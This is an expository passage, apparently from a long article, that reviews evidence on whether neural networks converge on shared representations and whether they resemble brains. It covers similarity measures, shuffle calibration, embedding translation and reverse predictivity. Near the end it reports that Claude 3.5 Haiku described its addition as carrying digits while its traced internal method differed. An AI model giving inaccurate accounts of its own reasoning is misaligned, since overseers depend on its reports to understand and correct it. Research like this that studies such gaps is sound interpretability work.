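*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more basic objection: the hypothesis never makes clear what networks are converging to. The probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so a representation could not come to resemble it. This is a fair criticism of the looser statements about reality, but it is less damaging to the mathematical version, in which networks converge to a definite table of numbers like the one for knives and forks.

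The team also tried a real example, counting how often colours appear within four pixels of one another in a set of small photographs and using the pointwise mutual information to arrange the colours in space. They then arranged 20 colour words using the distances between them inside two language models. Both arrangements roughly matched the one that describes how people perceive colours. This is a good result for such a crude method, but the data may already reflect human perception, because people who see colour wrote the text and engineers design cameras to suit human eyes.

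### Two measures of similarity

Researchers need a numerical measure of representational similarity to test whether real networks agree. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest neighbours, which compares the $k$ items closest to a given item in one network with the $k$ closest in the other. The item's score is the fraction of these $k$ neighbours that the two networks share, and the networks' score is the average over all items.

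Here is an invented example with five items and $k=2$. One network processes pictures and the other processes captions.

| Item | Nearest in the picture network | Nearest in the caption network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 1 of 2 |
| Sofa | chair, cat | chair, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Chair | sofa, dog | sofa, cat | 1 of 2 |

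The scores are 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Their average of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because each item has only four possible neighbours and two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average. The score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ items, so a score means little unless we know the number of items.

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA (the name uses "alignment" to mean similarity). It takes account of every pair of items, including those that are far apart. For each network, work out the inner product of every pair of items and enter it in a square table. Shift the numbers so that every row and column averages zero. Then multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by a term that makes the score 1 when the tables match:

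$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^{2}}}$$

Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the two shifted tables. In the simplest case, each network has a single neuron, and CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two neurons' responses. If one neuron responds to three items with −1, 0, 1 and the other with −2, 1, 1, the top of the fraction is 9, the bottom is $2\times6=12$, and CKA is 0.75. Doubling all of a network's activity doesn't change the score.

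CKA is a stricter measure than comparing nearest neighbours, because two networks can both place dogs near wolves but differ in how far they place both from teapots. The MIT team first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between networks of the same kind. They then compared nearest neighbours instead, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. This is a sensible reason, but choosing a measure after another has given a weak result makes the finding less secure.

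### Pictures and their captions

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues put 1,024 Wikipedia pictures through vision networks and the captions through language models, then compared each picture's $k=10$ nearest neighbours with those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Vision networks from the CLIP family matched the language models most closely, as expected, because they train on pictures together with text.

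The scores were low. The best was 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, so the two networks shared fewer than two of a typical item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. The team leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

The results also depend on the details of the method. The team averaged each language model's activity over all the words in the caption, and found no strong signal when they used only the last word. They also compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

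Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains why comparing a vision network with a language model is a better test of convergence than comparing two vision networks. Networks trained on the same dataset may form similar representations only because both learned its quirks, but a vision network and a language model have no dataset in common.

Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, isn't persuaded. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most of what we see and read is hard to translate between pictures and words. On the choice of test data more broadly, Phillip Isola, the team's senior member, told the magazine that scientists look for what is universal. He finds the cases where networks agree more compelling than those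 where they may not. But a claim about all good networks also needs to be tested on cases where they may disagree.

An experiment in the original paper partly supports Efros. The MIT team took another set of pictures with very detailed captions and had a language model summarise the captions to different lengths. Longer summaries scored higher, as the team had predicted, because a fuller caption shares more information with the picture. But this also means that the score depends a great deal on how thoroughly the caption describes the picture.

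### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that using centered kernel alignment (CKA) and keeping only the highest score each make large networks look more alike than they are.

Width, the number of neurons in a layer, inflates CKA scores. With many neurons and few items, random activity puts every item at nearly the same distance from every other. Each network's similarity table then has high values where an item is compared with itself and roughly equal values everywhere else, so two such tables match even if the networks have nothing in common. Nearest-neighbour comparisons are barely affected, because their chance level depends on $k$ and the number of items, not on the number of neurons.

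Depth causes a different error when the highest score among all pairs of layers is used to compare two networks. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores produced by chance will usually exceed the highest of 144. Better language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw scores would rise with skill even if their representations did not converge.

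The remedy is to shuffle. The researchers pair each picture with a caption chosen at random, which destroys any real relationship, and compute the score again. After many shuffles they take the value $\tau$ that a shuffled score exceeds only about 5% of the time, and use it as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. When the reported figure is the highest score over all the layers, the method also takes the highest score in each shuffle, so that the shuffled and real data have the same number of chances to score high by luck.

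They then repeated the experiment on Wikipedia pictures with 204 pairings of a vision network and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's skill from 0.86 to 0.45 and removed the steady rise with scale. For another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Comparisons between language models and networks trained on video showed the same pattern.

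Good networks of different kinds therefore increasingly place the same things near each other, but there is little evidence that their overall layouts converge. Even the distances between neighbours don't match. Gröger and colleagues call the claim about neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the MIT team's hypothesis, since networks that shared a whole geometry would also share neighbourhoods. They told EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the MIT team responded constructively.

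This is the most careful test of the hypothesis so far. It also eases the worry about the MIT team's choice of measure, because nearest neighbours are the more reliable of the two. The part of the hypothesis it supports is quite modest, though. EPFL gives the example of cars lying near other cars and animals near other animals, which a network could learn without learning anything deep about the structure of reality.

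Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why objects might have the same neighbours in different networks even though the distances between them differ. They propose that every network represents an object as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each of a small set of attributes. For a dog, these might be furry, four-legged and tame. An object's attributes are largely the same across networks, but their weights differ. Two objects that share enough attributes will therefore be close together in any good network, while the exact distances will vary.

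To test this, they trained an additional network to break each pattern of activity into a few separate features. These features usually matched across networks better than the raw activity did. They also found that language models' representations match more closely for common words than for rare ones. English has many rare words for ordinary things, so the match must depend on the amount of training data as well as on the world the words describe.

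### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling removes similarity due to chance, but not similarity that comes from the input itself. When two networks with random weights receive the same sentences, sentences that share many words will tend to produce similar activity within each network, so the two networks' representations will be somewhat similar before any training.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models from eight families, and to untrained versions of the same models. They compared the models' representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.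 They conclude that a large part of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

The CKA figures need caution because the paper does not calibrate them by shuffling, and every model has more neurons in a layer than there were problems, which inflates CKA. The scores for trained models also vary by layer, averaging 0.944 in the middle layers, higher than the untrained figure, and 0.274 in the layers after the model has settled on an answer. (The paper separately gives 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.) The result for neighbours is more convincing. Usama and Chang used $k=5$, so chance would give less than 0.01, yet untrained models agreed on more than half of their neighbours. Any study that compares language models should report the score for untrained models, because a high score without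 that baseline is weak evidence that the similarity was learned.

The same paper compares easy problems, which most of the models solved, with hard ones, which most of them failed. CKA was higher on the hard problems (0.897) than on the easy ones (0.830), although if models converge because they capture reality, we might expect them to be most alike where they succeed. In mathematics, however, CKA was higher on the easy problems (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed at it must resemble one another, but they admit that they thought of this explanation afterwards. A model can also encode a question well and still fail to answer it. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears, but it makes it harder to treat similarity as a sign of understanding.

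### Translating without a dictionary

A stricter test of shared structure is to translate between two networks' representations without telling the translator which items correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. They gave their program, vec2vec, one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages, so it had no matched pairs to learn from.

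vec2vec converts vectors from each model into a common space and then into the other model's space. It is trained to meet three requirements. A second network, trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, should be unable to do so. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return close to where it began. Passages whose vectors were close together should also stay close after translation.

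The team tested the program on new passages from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia text. For each translated vector, the program had to find the right match among 8,192 candidates. It succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

Three of the models were built on BERT, an earlier language network, and their vectors found the right match at least 99% of the time even without translation. Their similarity seems to be inherited from BERT. For models built on different networks, the untranslated vectors did no better than chance, but the translated ones still did very well, which is strong evidence of a common structure.

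The structure is less universal than the paper's title suggests. When the team tried medical records instead, the success rate for models built on different networks was 60% for one pair and 1% for another. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

These results suggest that two text models share more than neighbourhoods, at least for the kind of text the program trained on. They don't contradict the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with image and video networks. Jha and colleagues assume that both models work with text in the same language, and people wrote all of that text, so the shared structure could come from the world or from the way English speakers write about it.

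### Away from human language

Networks that learn from something other than text avoid this problem. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict what will happen after an action. They trained the models in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. Every model had the same kind of predictor but received its images through a different vision network, which stayed fixed during training. They then checked whether the predictors became more alike as they learned.

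Predictors that received images from transformers, the design used in most current language models, generally learned similar representations. At the start of training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that fed them, but they grew more alike as training went on, so they can't simply have copied the likeness between the vision networks. The predictor that worked with a ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters, stayed different from the rest.

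Li and colleagues infer from this that architecture strongly constrains convergence. That may be right, but the model with the ResNet also performed worst on four of the five tasks, and under the original hypothesis weak networks should learn different representations. A fair test would need a ResNet that performs as well as the transformers.

Chemistry is further removed from human culture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, some take strings of letters that stand for a molecule or protein, and some take natural language, but they represent matter in significantly similar ways. Some of the models have the symmetries of physics built in, so that rotating a molecule makes no difference, and others don't. The similarity therefore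 doesn't depend entirely on that design choice.

Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a study of seven independently developed programs that calculate how atoms interact. The researchers chose reference arrangements of atoms and described everything else by its relation to them, which let them compare the representations of all seven programs in one space. The programs organised the surroundings of atoms in very similar ways and preserved patterns such as periodic table trends.

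A program that learns from the positions and energies of atoms can't have learned how to group atoms from English sentences. But people still influence the data. These models usually learn from simulations, most of which use the same family of approximations, so the models may all share any systematic error in those approximations. Even so, they are the best examples so far of networks that agree because of how the world is.

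### World, data or architecture

The agreement between pictures and captions can't be an accident of measurement, because it passes the shuffling test. Architecture can't easily explain it either. Untrained networks might agree a little, because photographs of the sea are mostly blue and their captions often contain the word "sea", but that wouldn't explain why agreement is higher with more capable language models. The networks must have learned something in common from their different data.

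It is harder to tell whether networks agree because of how the world is structured or because of what people choose to record. People photograph weddings and write about them a great deal, so a vision network and a language model will probably both group weddings together, though nothing in physics requires it. Dogs would resemble wolves more than teapots even if nobody photographed them. The published scores average over both kinds of grouping. Researchers could score the two separately, or train a vision network on footage from cameras that nobody aimed, and see how much agreement remains.

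Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a difficulty from the philosophy of mind. A state inside a network may respond to several things that often occur together, and we can't tell from similarity scores which of them it represents. If most photographs of huskies include snow, two networks may both group those photographs together, one because of the dogs and the other because of the snow, and their neighbour lists would be identical. Landau and Keren recommend studying which parts of a network use each representation, and for what.

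Architecture matters most when networks of the same type process the same input, as seen in the untrained language models. This is the usual situation in AI, where most leading systems are transformers. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that run well on existing chips. Both habits would make AI systems alike even if many other kinds of intelligence were possible.

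The evidence supports a limited form of convergence. Good networks tend to agree on which things belong together, and results from models of matter suggest that some of this agreement comes from the world. For pictures and text, nobody has yet measured how much comes from the world and how much from human choices about what to record. Agreement among networks also does not make them human-like. The seven programs from the Imperial study organise atoms in much the same way, but there is no particular reason to think a chemist's brain does the same.

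## Whether networks resemble the brain

Networks that resemble one another could still all differ from the brain. Neuroscientists have directly compared networks with brains for more than a decade, mostly in vision, because they can show a person, a monkey and a network the same photograph and record the activity inside each.

### How researchers score a match

To study the human brain, researchers usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and gives one reading for each voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. In macaque monkeys, they can use implanted electrodes to record from single neurons or small groups of them. Much of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects.

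The standard test checks whether a network's activity predicts the brain's responses. Suppose that picture $i$ produces a list of $p$ numbers, $x_i$, in one layer of the network and the response $y_i$ in a neuron or voxel. On a training set of pictures, the researchers find the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\big(y_i-w\cdot x_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_j^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The researchers then keep the weights fixed and predict the responses $\hat y_i$ to new pictures. A common score is the share of the variance that the predictions explain,

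$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict brain data, instead uses the correlation between predicted and actual responses. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), which introduced an early version, takes the median correlation over all the neurons in an area.

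Most studies in the field use linear maps of this kind. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies of language models and found that 22 used one.

A good score doesn't show that the network works like the brain. Daily ice cream sales in a seaside town would predict the number of people in the sea quite well, because both depend on the weather, but studying the sales wouldn't explain how people swim. In the standard test, the pictures have the same role as the weather. If a network and a neuron both respond more to furry things, their activity will rise and fall together from picture to picture, even if they detect fur in different ways.

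A layer may have thousands of units, and the map can also predict well when many of them have no counterpart in the brain, because it can give those units almost no weight. Researchers usually try many layers and report the one that predicts best.

### The case for convergence

In the early 2010s, Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained networks to name the objects in photographs and found that the networks' units responded much as neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex do. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre's *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), that work also found that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained to predict the neurons' responses directly. We would expect this if recognising objects pushes brains and networks toward the same features.

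In the largest study to argue for convergence, Shen and colleagues compared 630 models with brain scans of four people. The models were 594 vision networks and 36 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The vision networks processed the photographs that the four people had seen in the scanner, and the language models processed a caption of each photograph. The team used CKA rather than a linear map to measure the similarity between every layer of every model and 180 regions of the cortex, which gave more than 60 million measurements.

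Models that did better on standard benchmarks also matched the brain more closely. The correlation between performance and match was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks. These correlations measure how closely the match follows performance, not how close the match is. For vision networks, accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in the match ($0.53^2\approx0.28$).

Better models also tend to be bigger, and extra width can raise CKA by itself. In a later summary, Shen and colleagues report that the correlations fall to 0.54 for language models and 0.31 for vision networks when they control for the number of parameters. Performance then accounts for about 29% and 10% of the remaining variation. The trend remains, but it is much weaker than in the headline figures. Some of the 36 language models are also fine-tuned versions of others on the list, so there are fewer than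 36 independent cases.

The team also followed some models through training. The vision networks reached about 85% of their final match after 20% of training. The language models' match levelled off after about 10%, while their benchmark scores improved later. The team used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one quantity help predict the next values of another. The match helped predict performance in nine cases out of ten, while performance helped predict the match in only three. Shen and colleagues suggest that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can reach high performance.

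It is too early to say that a network must match the brain to perform well. A benchmark score can stay near chance until a model is fairly good, whereas centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the match, can rise as soon as the model has learned anything about which scenes are alike. The match would then appear before the score improved, even if performance didn't depend on it. To show that the match is necessary, someone would have to train a network while keeping the match low and find that it performed worse.

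The people in the scanner saw pictures and read no captions, so a close match between language models and their brain responses can't show that the models process language as people do. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) used vision networks and language models to predict the responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 captioned pictures. The pattern of results was very similar in the two species, even though macaques can't read. They conclude that language models can predict human vision because language reflects the statistical structure of the visual world.

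That structure could plausibly have shaped both brains and networks. But the person who wrote each caption had already looked at the picture and picked out what matters, so a human visual system did much of the processing before the language model started. Some of the model's match with the brain could therefore come from the people who wrote the captions.

Comparisons that use the same words for both systems avoid this difficulty. In an experiment led by Ariel Goldstein, people listened to a 30-minute podcast while researchers recorded their brain activity. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) reported that early brain responses matched the shallow layers of language models and later responses matched the deeper ones, most clearly in language regions such as Broca's area. A similar order of processing is closer to a shared mechanism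 than similar groupings are. The likeness is still loose, because any system must identify a word before working out its meaning in context.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that, among the vision models it examined, those that matched human fMRI responses more closely also resembled one another more and generalised better. If there were many equally good ways to see, we might expect the networks that generalise well to differ more from one another.

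### How alike two brains are

A network's similarity to a brain is easier to interpret when compared with the similarity between two brains. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) measured how much eight people's brains share a representational geometry. They used the same collection of scans as Shen and colleagues, in which each person viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of which no other participant saw.

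For each person, the team trained an encoder to turn brain responses into short vectors, guided only by the requirement that repeated viewings of a picture give nearly the same vector. They then looked for a rotation that would align one person's vectors with another's without knowing which pictures corresponded, much as vec2vec does for text. A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so this works only if the two sets of vectors already have nearly the same shape.

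They tested the rotations on 515 pictures that all eight people had seen. After translation from one brain to another, the right picture ranked first 78% of the time. Its average rank was 2.7, compared with 258 expected by chance.

People share genes and grow up in similar ways, so the similarity between their brains is homology more than convergence. It still sets a demanding standard for networks. The team also used a linear map to carry each person's responses into the space of an existing vision network, and compared people there. The right picture's average rank was 5.5 with the best vision network and 7.9 with a language model. A network's space can evidently hold much of what two brains have in common, although a linear map was needed to find that part of the space.

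### Predicting in both directions

Activity in one brain can be used to predict activity in another, and the reverse. The usual test of a network only measures how well the network predicts the brain. The invented example below, with a network of three units and a brain of two neurons, shows what that test can miss.

| Picture | Fur unit | Eyes unit | Watermark unit | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
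| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog, with watermark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fur coat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fish, with watermark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A equals twice the fur unit plus the eyes unit, and neuron B equals the eyes unit. The network therefore predicts both neurons exactly and gets a perfect score on the standard test. In the other direction, the neurons predict the eyes unit (B) and the fur unit (half the difference between A and B). They can't predict the watermark unit, because the two dog pictures produce identical responses in the brain. The standard test doesn't detect this difference because it only measures how well the network predicts the neurons.

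Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto used artificial networks to predict the activity of macaque neurons, and used the neurons to predict the activity of the networks' units. *Reverse Predictivity* reports that networks with high scores explained about 50% of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) neurons, but often contained units that the neurons could not predict. The group found no such asymmetry when it predicted one monkey's neurons from another's.

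According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 pictures of ten things, such as a bear, a chair and a face, against varied backgrounds, and another 300 of the same things as outlines, drawings and other stylised forms. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier presentation of the work, reports recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The mismatch appeared in networks of very different designs, including a transformer and AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the modern boom in image recognition.

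A few hundred recording sites sample a tiny part of IT, so perhaps the missing units have counterparts that the electrodes never touched. But Muzellec and Kar compared the units that neurons predicted best with those they predicted worst, and the best-predicted units were also better at predicting how accurately people and macaques told the objects apart. This makes the sampling explanation less likely, because if the electrodes had missed neurons at random, there would be no obvious reason for the corresponding units to be less relevant to behaviour.

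The linear map itself may account for some of the failure. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a single network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A linear map predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, because the last step of each layer passes the activity through a nonlinear function. When the team inverted that function, applied a linear map and then reapplied the function, the predictions were much better, and the method also distinguished between layers more accurately.

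To test networks fairly, Thobani and colleagues propose finding the strictest kind of map that still predicts one animal's brain from another's, then testing networks with the same kind of map in both directions. This removes the usual guesswork about how strict a test should be, because the standard comes from comparing animals. The York study's comparison between monkeys follows the same idea and is the main reason to take the mismatch seriously.

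Studies using video, and studies of monkeys performing a task, have found further differences. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, found that networks trained on video predicted macaque IT slightly better than networks trained on still images. But when the team changed how the videos looked, the activity in IT generalised across the change, and every kind of network failed to. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with macaques that either looked at pictures passively or had to tell objects apart. The networks predicted IT less well during the task than during passive viewing, although they were built to recognise objects. Both studies and the reverse test come from Kar's group, so it matters that a group in Tübingen has reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

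### When every network passes

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The networks differed in design, training data and objective, yet several tied for first place in most brain regions. On the linear test, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's scan did. Scans are noisy, so matching another person's scan is easier than it sounds. The same caution applies to Shen and colleagues' claim that the top language models reach the limit set by noise in 88% of brain regions.

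The Tübingen team tried to separate the tied networks by looking at how each brain region relates to the others. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, predicts activity in the same region of someone else's brain well and activity in higher regions less well. Every region has such a profile, and the profiles are very stable from person to person. A network that truly resembles a region should reproduce its profile.

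None of the 47 networks did so as well as another brain did. Networks from the V-JEPA 2 family, which learn by filling in missing parts of videos, scored highest overall on the usual measures but had poor profiles in most regions. On the linear test, they predicted primary visual cortex and higher regions about equally well. Such a network is useful for forecasting brain activity, but it can't be a good model of any one region, because the regions do different things.

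### Networks with random weights

In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested how well networks match the brain before any training. They built networks of three designs, enlarged them in various ways, and used a linear map to predict the responses of human and macaque visual cortex from each network. Extra units made little difference to transformers or to networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, predicted the responses much better as they gained features, and came close to a trained AlexNet.

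The linear map is still trained, and a large set of random features gives it many to draw on. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two designs also had many random features and did not improve. Something about convolution matches the visual cortex. Engineers modelled the convolutional design partly on that cortex, so much of the match may come from copying.

Language models raise the same problem. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues that compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Bigger models had seemed to match the brain better, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers counted only what training added.

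### Switching off the brain-like parts

All of these tests rest on correlation. To find out whether a model depends on its brain-like parts, researchers can remove them. ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (October 2026) reported such an experiment by researchers in the Netherlands and the United States. People and 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters solved the same puzzles, completing patterns such as AAABAAA. The people wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG).

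The researchers examined the models' attention heads, which determine what earlier parts of the input a model uses at each step. Some of the heads that best matched the EEG picked out the odd item in a pattern, as people's eyes do, and removing them barely affected performance. Others tracked the repeated items, and removing these heads caused a small drop in performance. The models depended far more on another group called function vector heads. Removing the top 12.5% of these lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing heads at random.

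Researchers identify function vector heads by their effect on the answer, so removing them should do damage. The informative result is that the models could still solve the puzzles without the heads that most resembled human brain activity. But this doesn't prove that people solve the puzzles differently. EEG picks up broad signals through the skull, and much of what it recorded may have come from looking at the pattern. People could have a counterpart to the function vector heads that left little trace in the recording.

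Brains and networks may also learn differently. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for corresponding signals in the human brain, but the order and location of the signals they found did not fit what a biologically plausible form of backpropagation would produce. They conclude that brains and networks may hold similar content but probably acquire it by different means.

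### Whether better AI is more brain-like

Shen and colleagues expect the match with the brain to grow as AI improves. Linsley and colleagues argue that in vision the match stopped growing some years ago. They base this on three comparisons that all measure progress by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

On Brain-Score, networks became better at predicting inferior temporal (IT) neurons until they reached about 70% accuracy and explained about half the variance. Beyond that point, the more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. The same pattern appeared in separate recordings made while monkeys looked at different parts of each picture. Of the hundreds of networks in that comparison, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than a MobileNet from 2019.

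For the remaining comparison, people marked the parts of a picture that help to identify the object, and the team worked out which pixels most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people most closely captured about half the variation in their markings. More accurate networks matched people less well, because they had begun to use cues such as background textures and even watermarks.

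These declines should be interpreted with some care because the trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, and the team located the turning points in the same data it used to show the decline. The most accurate networks it tested date from around 2023, so the comparison omits the vision systems in today's leading models. But three kinds of data show a similar turn, so a quirk in one of them is unlikely to explain it.

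Linsley and colleagues and Shen and colleagues drew their vision networks from the same public library, so the networks are unlikely to explain their disagreement. The measurements are a more likely explanation. An fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, and CKA summarises the similarities among all the pictures, so together they could show a coarse likeness that keeps growing while the match with individual neurons gets worse. Shen and colleagues also fitted one trend to all 594 networks, whereas Linsley and colleagues followed the best ones. Each team could run its analysis on the other's data to find out how much of the disagreement is real.

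Höfling and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both results. Natural scenes have strong regularities, and any system that learns to see will pick up general-purpose features suited to them. Networks improve at first largely by learning these features, which makes them more like brains. But many different methods can be built on the same features, and a network that keeps improving may settle on one that no brain uses. This fits the reverse test well, since the units that can be predicted from neurons' responses would be the shared features, and the rest would belong to the network's own method.

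For language, the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models still match the brain better. López-Cardona and colleagues cite work by Antonello and colleagues in which the match grew with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling brought a similar gain. They also cite Hosseini and colleagues, who found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, were already close to the best match. Models trained on billions of words predicted text better but matched the brain hardly any better. Even in Shen and colleagues' study, the match in the middle layers of language models rose early in training and then declined moderately, while the match in the deepest layers kept improving.

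The result can depend on the measure here too. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 networks trained on EEG recordings, using data from six people who watched a television comedy. Networks that captured more of the EEG signal were more like one another. These networks also matched language models more closely on CKA, but showed no consistent trend on nearest-neighbour comparisons. Gröger and colleagues found the opposite pattern for pictures and captions.

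On balance, networks seem to become more like the brain as they become more capable, but only up to a point, and there is good evidence that vision networks have passed it. Developers can still deliberately make a network more brain-like. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a model that was trained on the responses of macaque neurons, then shrunk to a thousandth of its original size, and that predicted the visual cortex better than any large system. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked, which made the networks match IT better and make more human-like decisions. In both cases the likeness came from data about primates, so the networks did not converge on it independently.

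## When systems reach the same result by different methods

Most comparisons between networks and brains show which patterns of activity occur together, but not the steps that lead from a question to an answer. For a few tasks, researchers have traced some of those steps or found inputs that reveal them. The best-studied cases are in arithmetic, image recognition and chess.

### Adding 36 and 59

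Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, can add two-digit numbers without writing out any working. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes the steps hard to read directly from the neurons, so they trained a replacement network that imitates the neurons using 30 million "features". Few features are active at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers then followed how one feature influenced another, from the question to the answer.

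The model uses two paths at once. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1 to the tens column. The model has no separate carrying step, because the approximate total already includes the extra ten. Like most adults, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. Some people who are quick at mental arithmetic may also combine an estimate with a last digit, as the model does, but schools don't usually teach addition that way.

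When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums.

This would be hard to discover from the model's answers alone, because even a mistake can look human when the method behind it is different. If the approximate path came out at 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry the 1.

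The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so the model can find the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the team made the change in the model itself and not in the replacement network.

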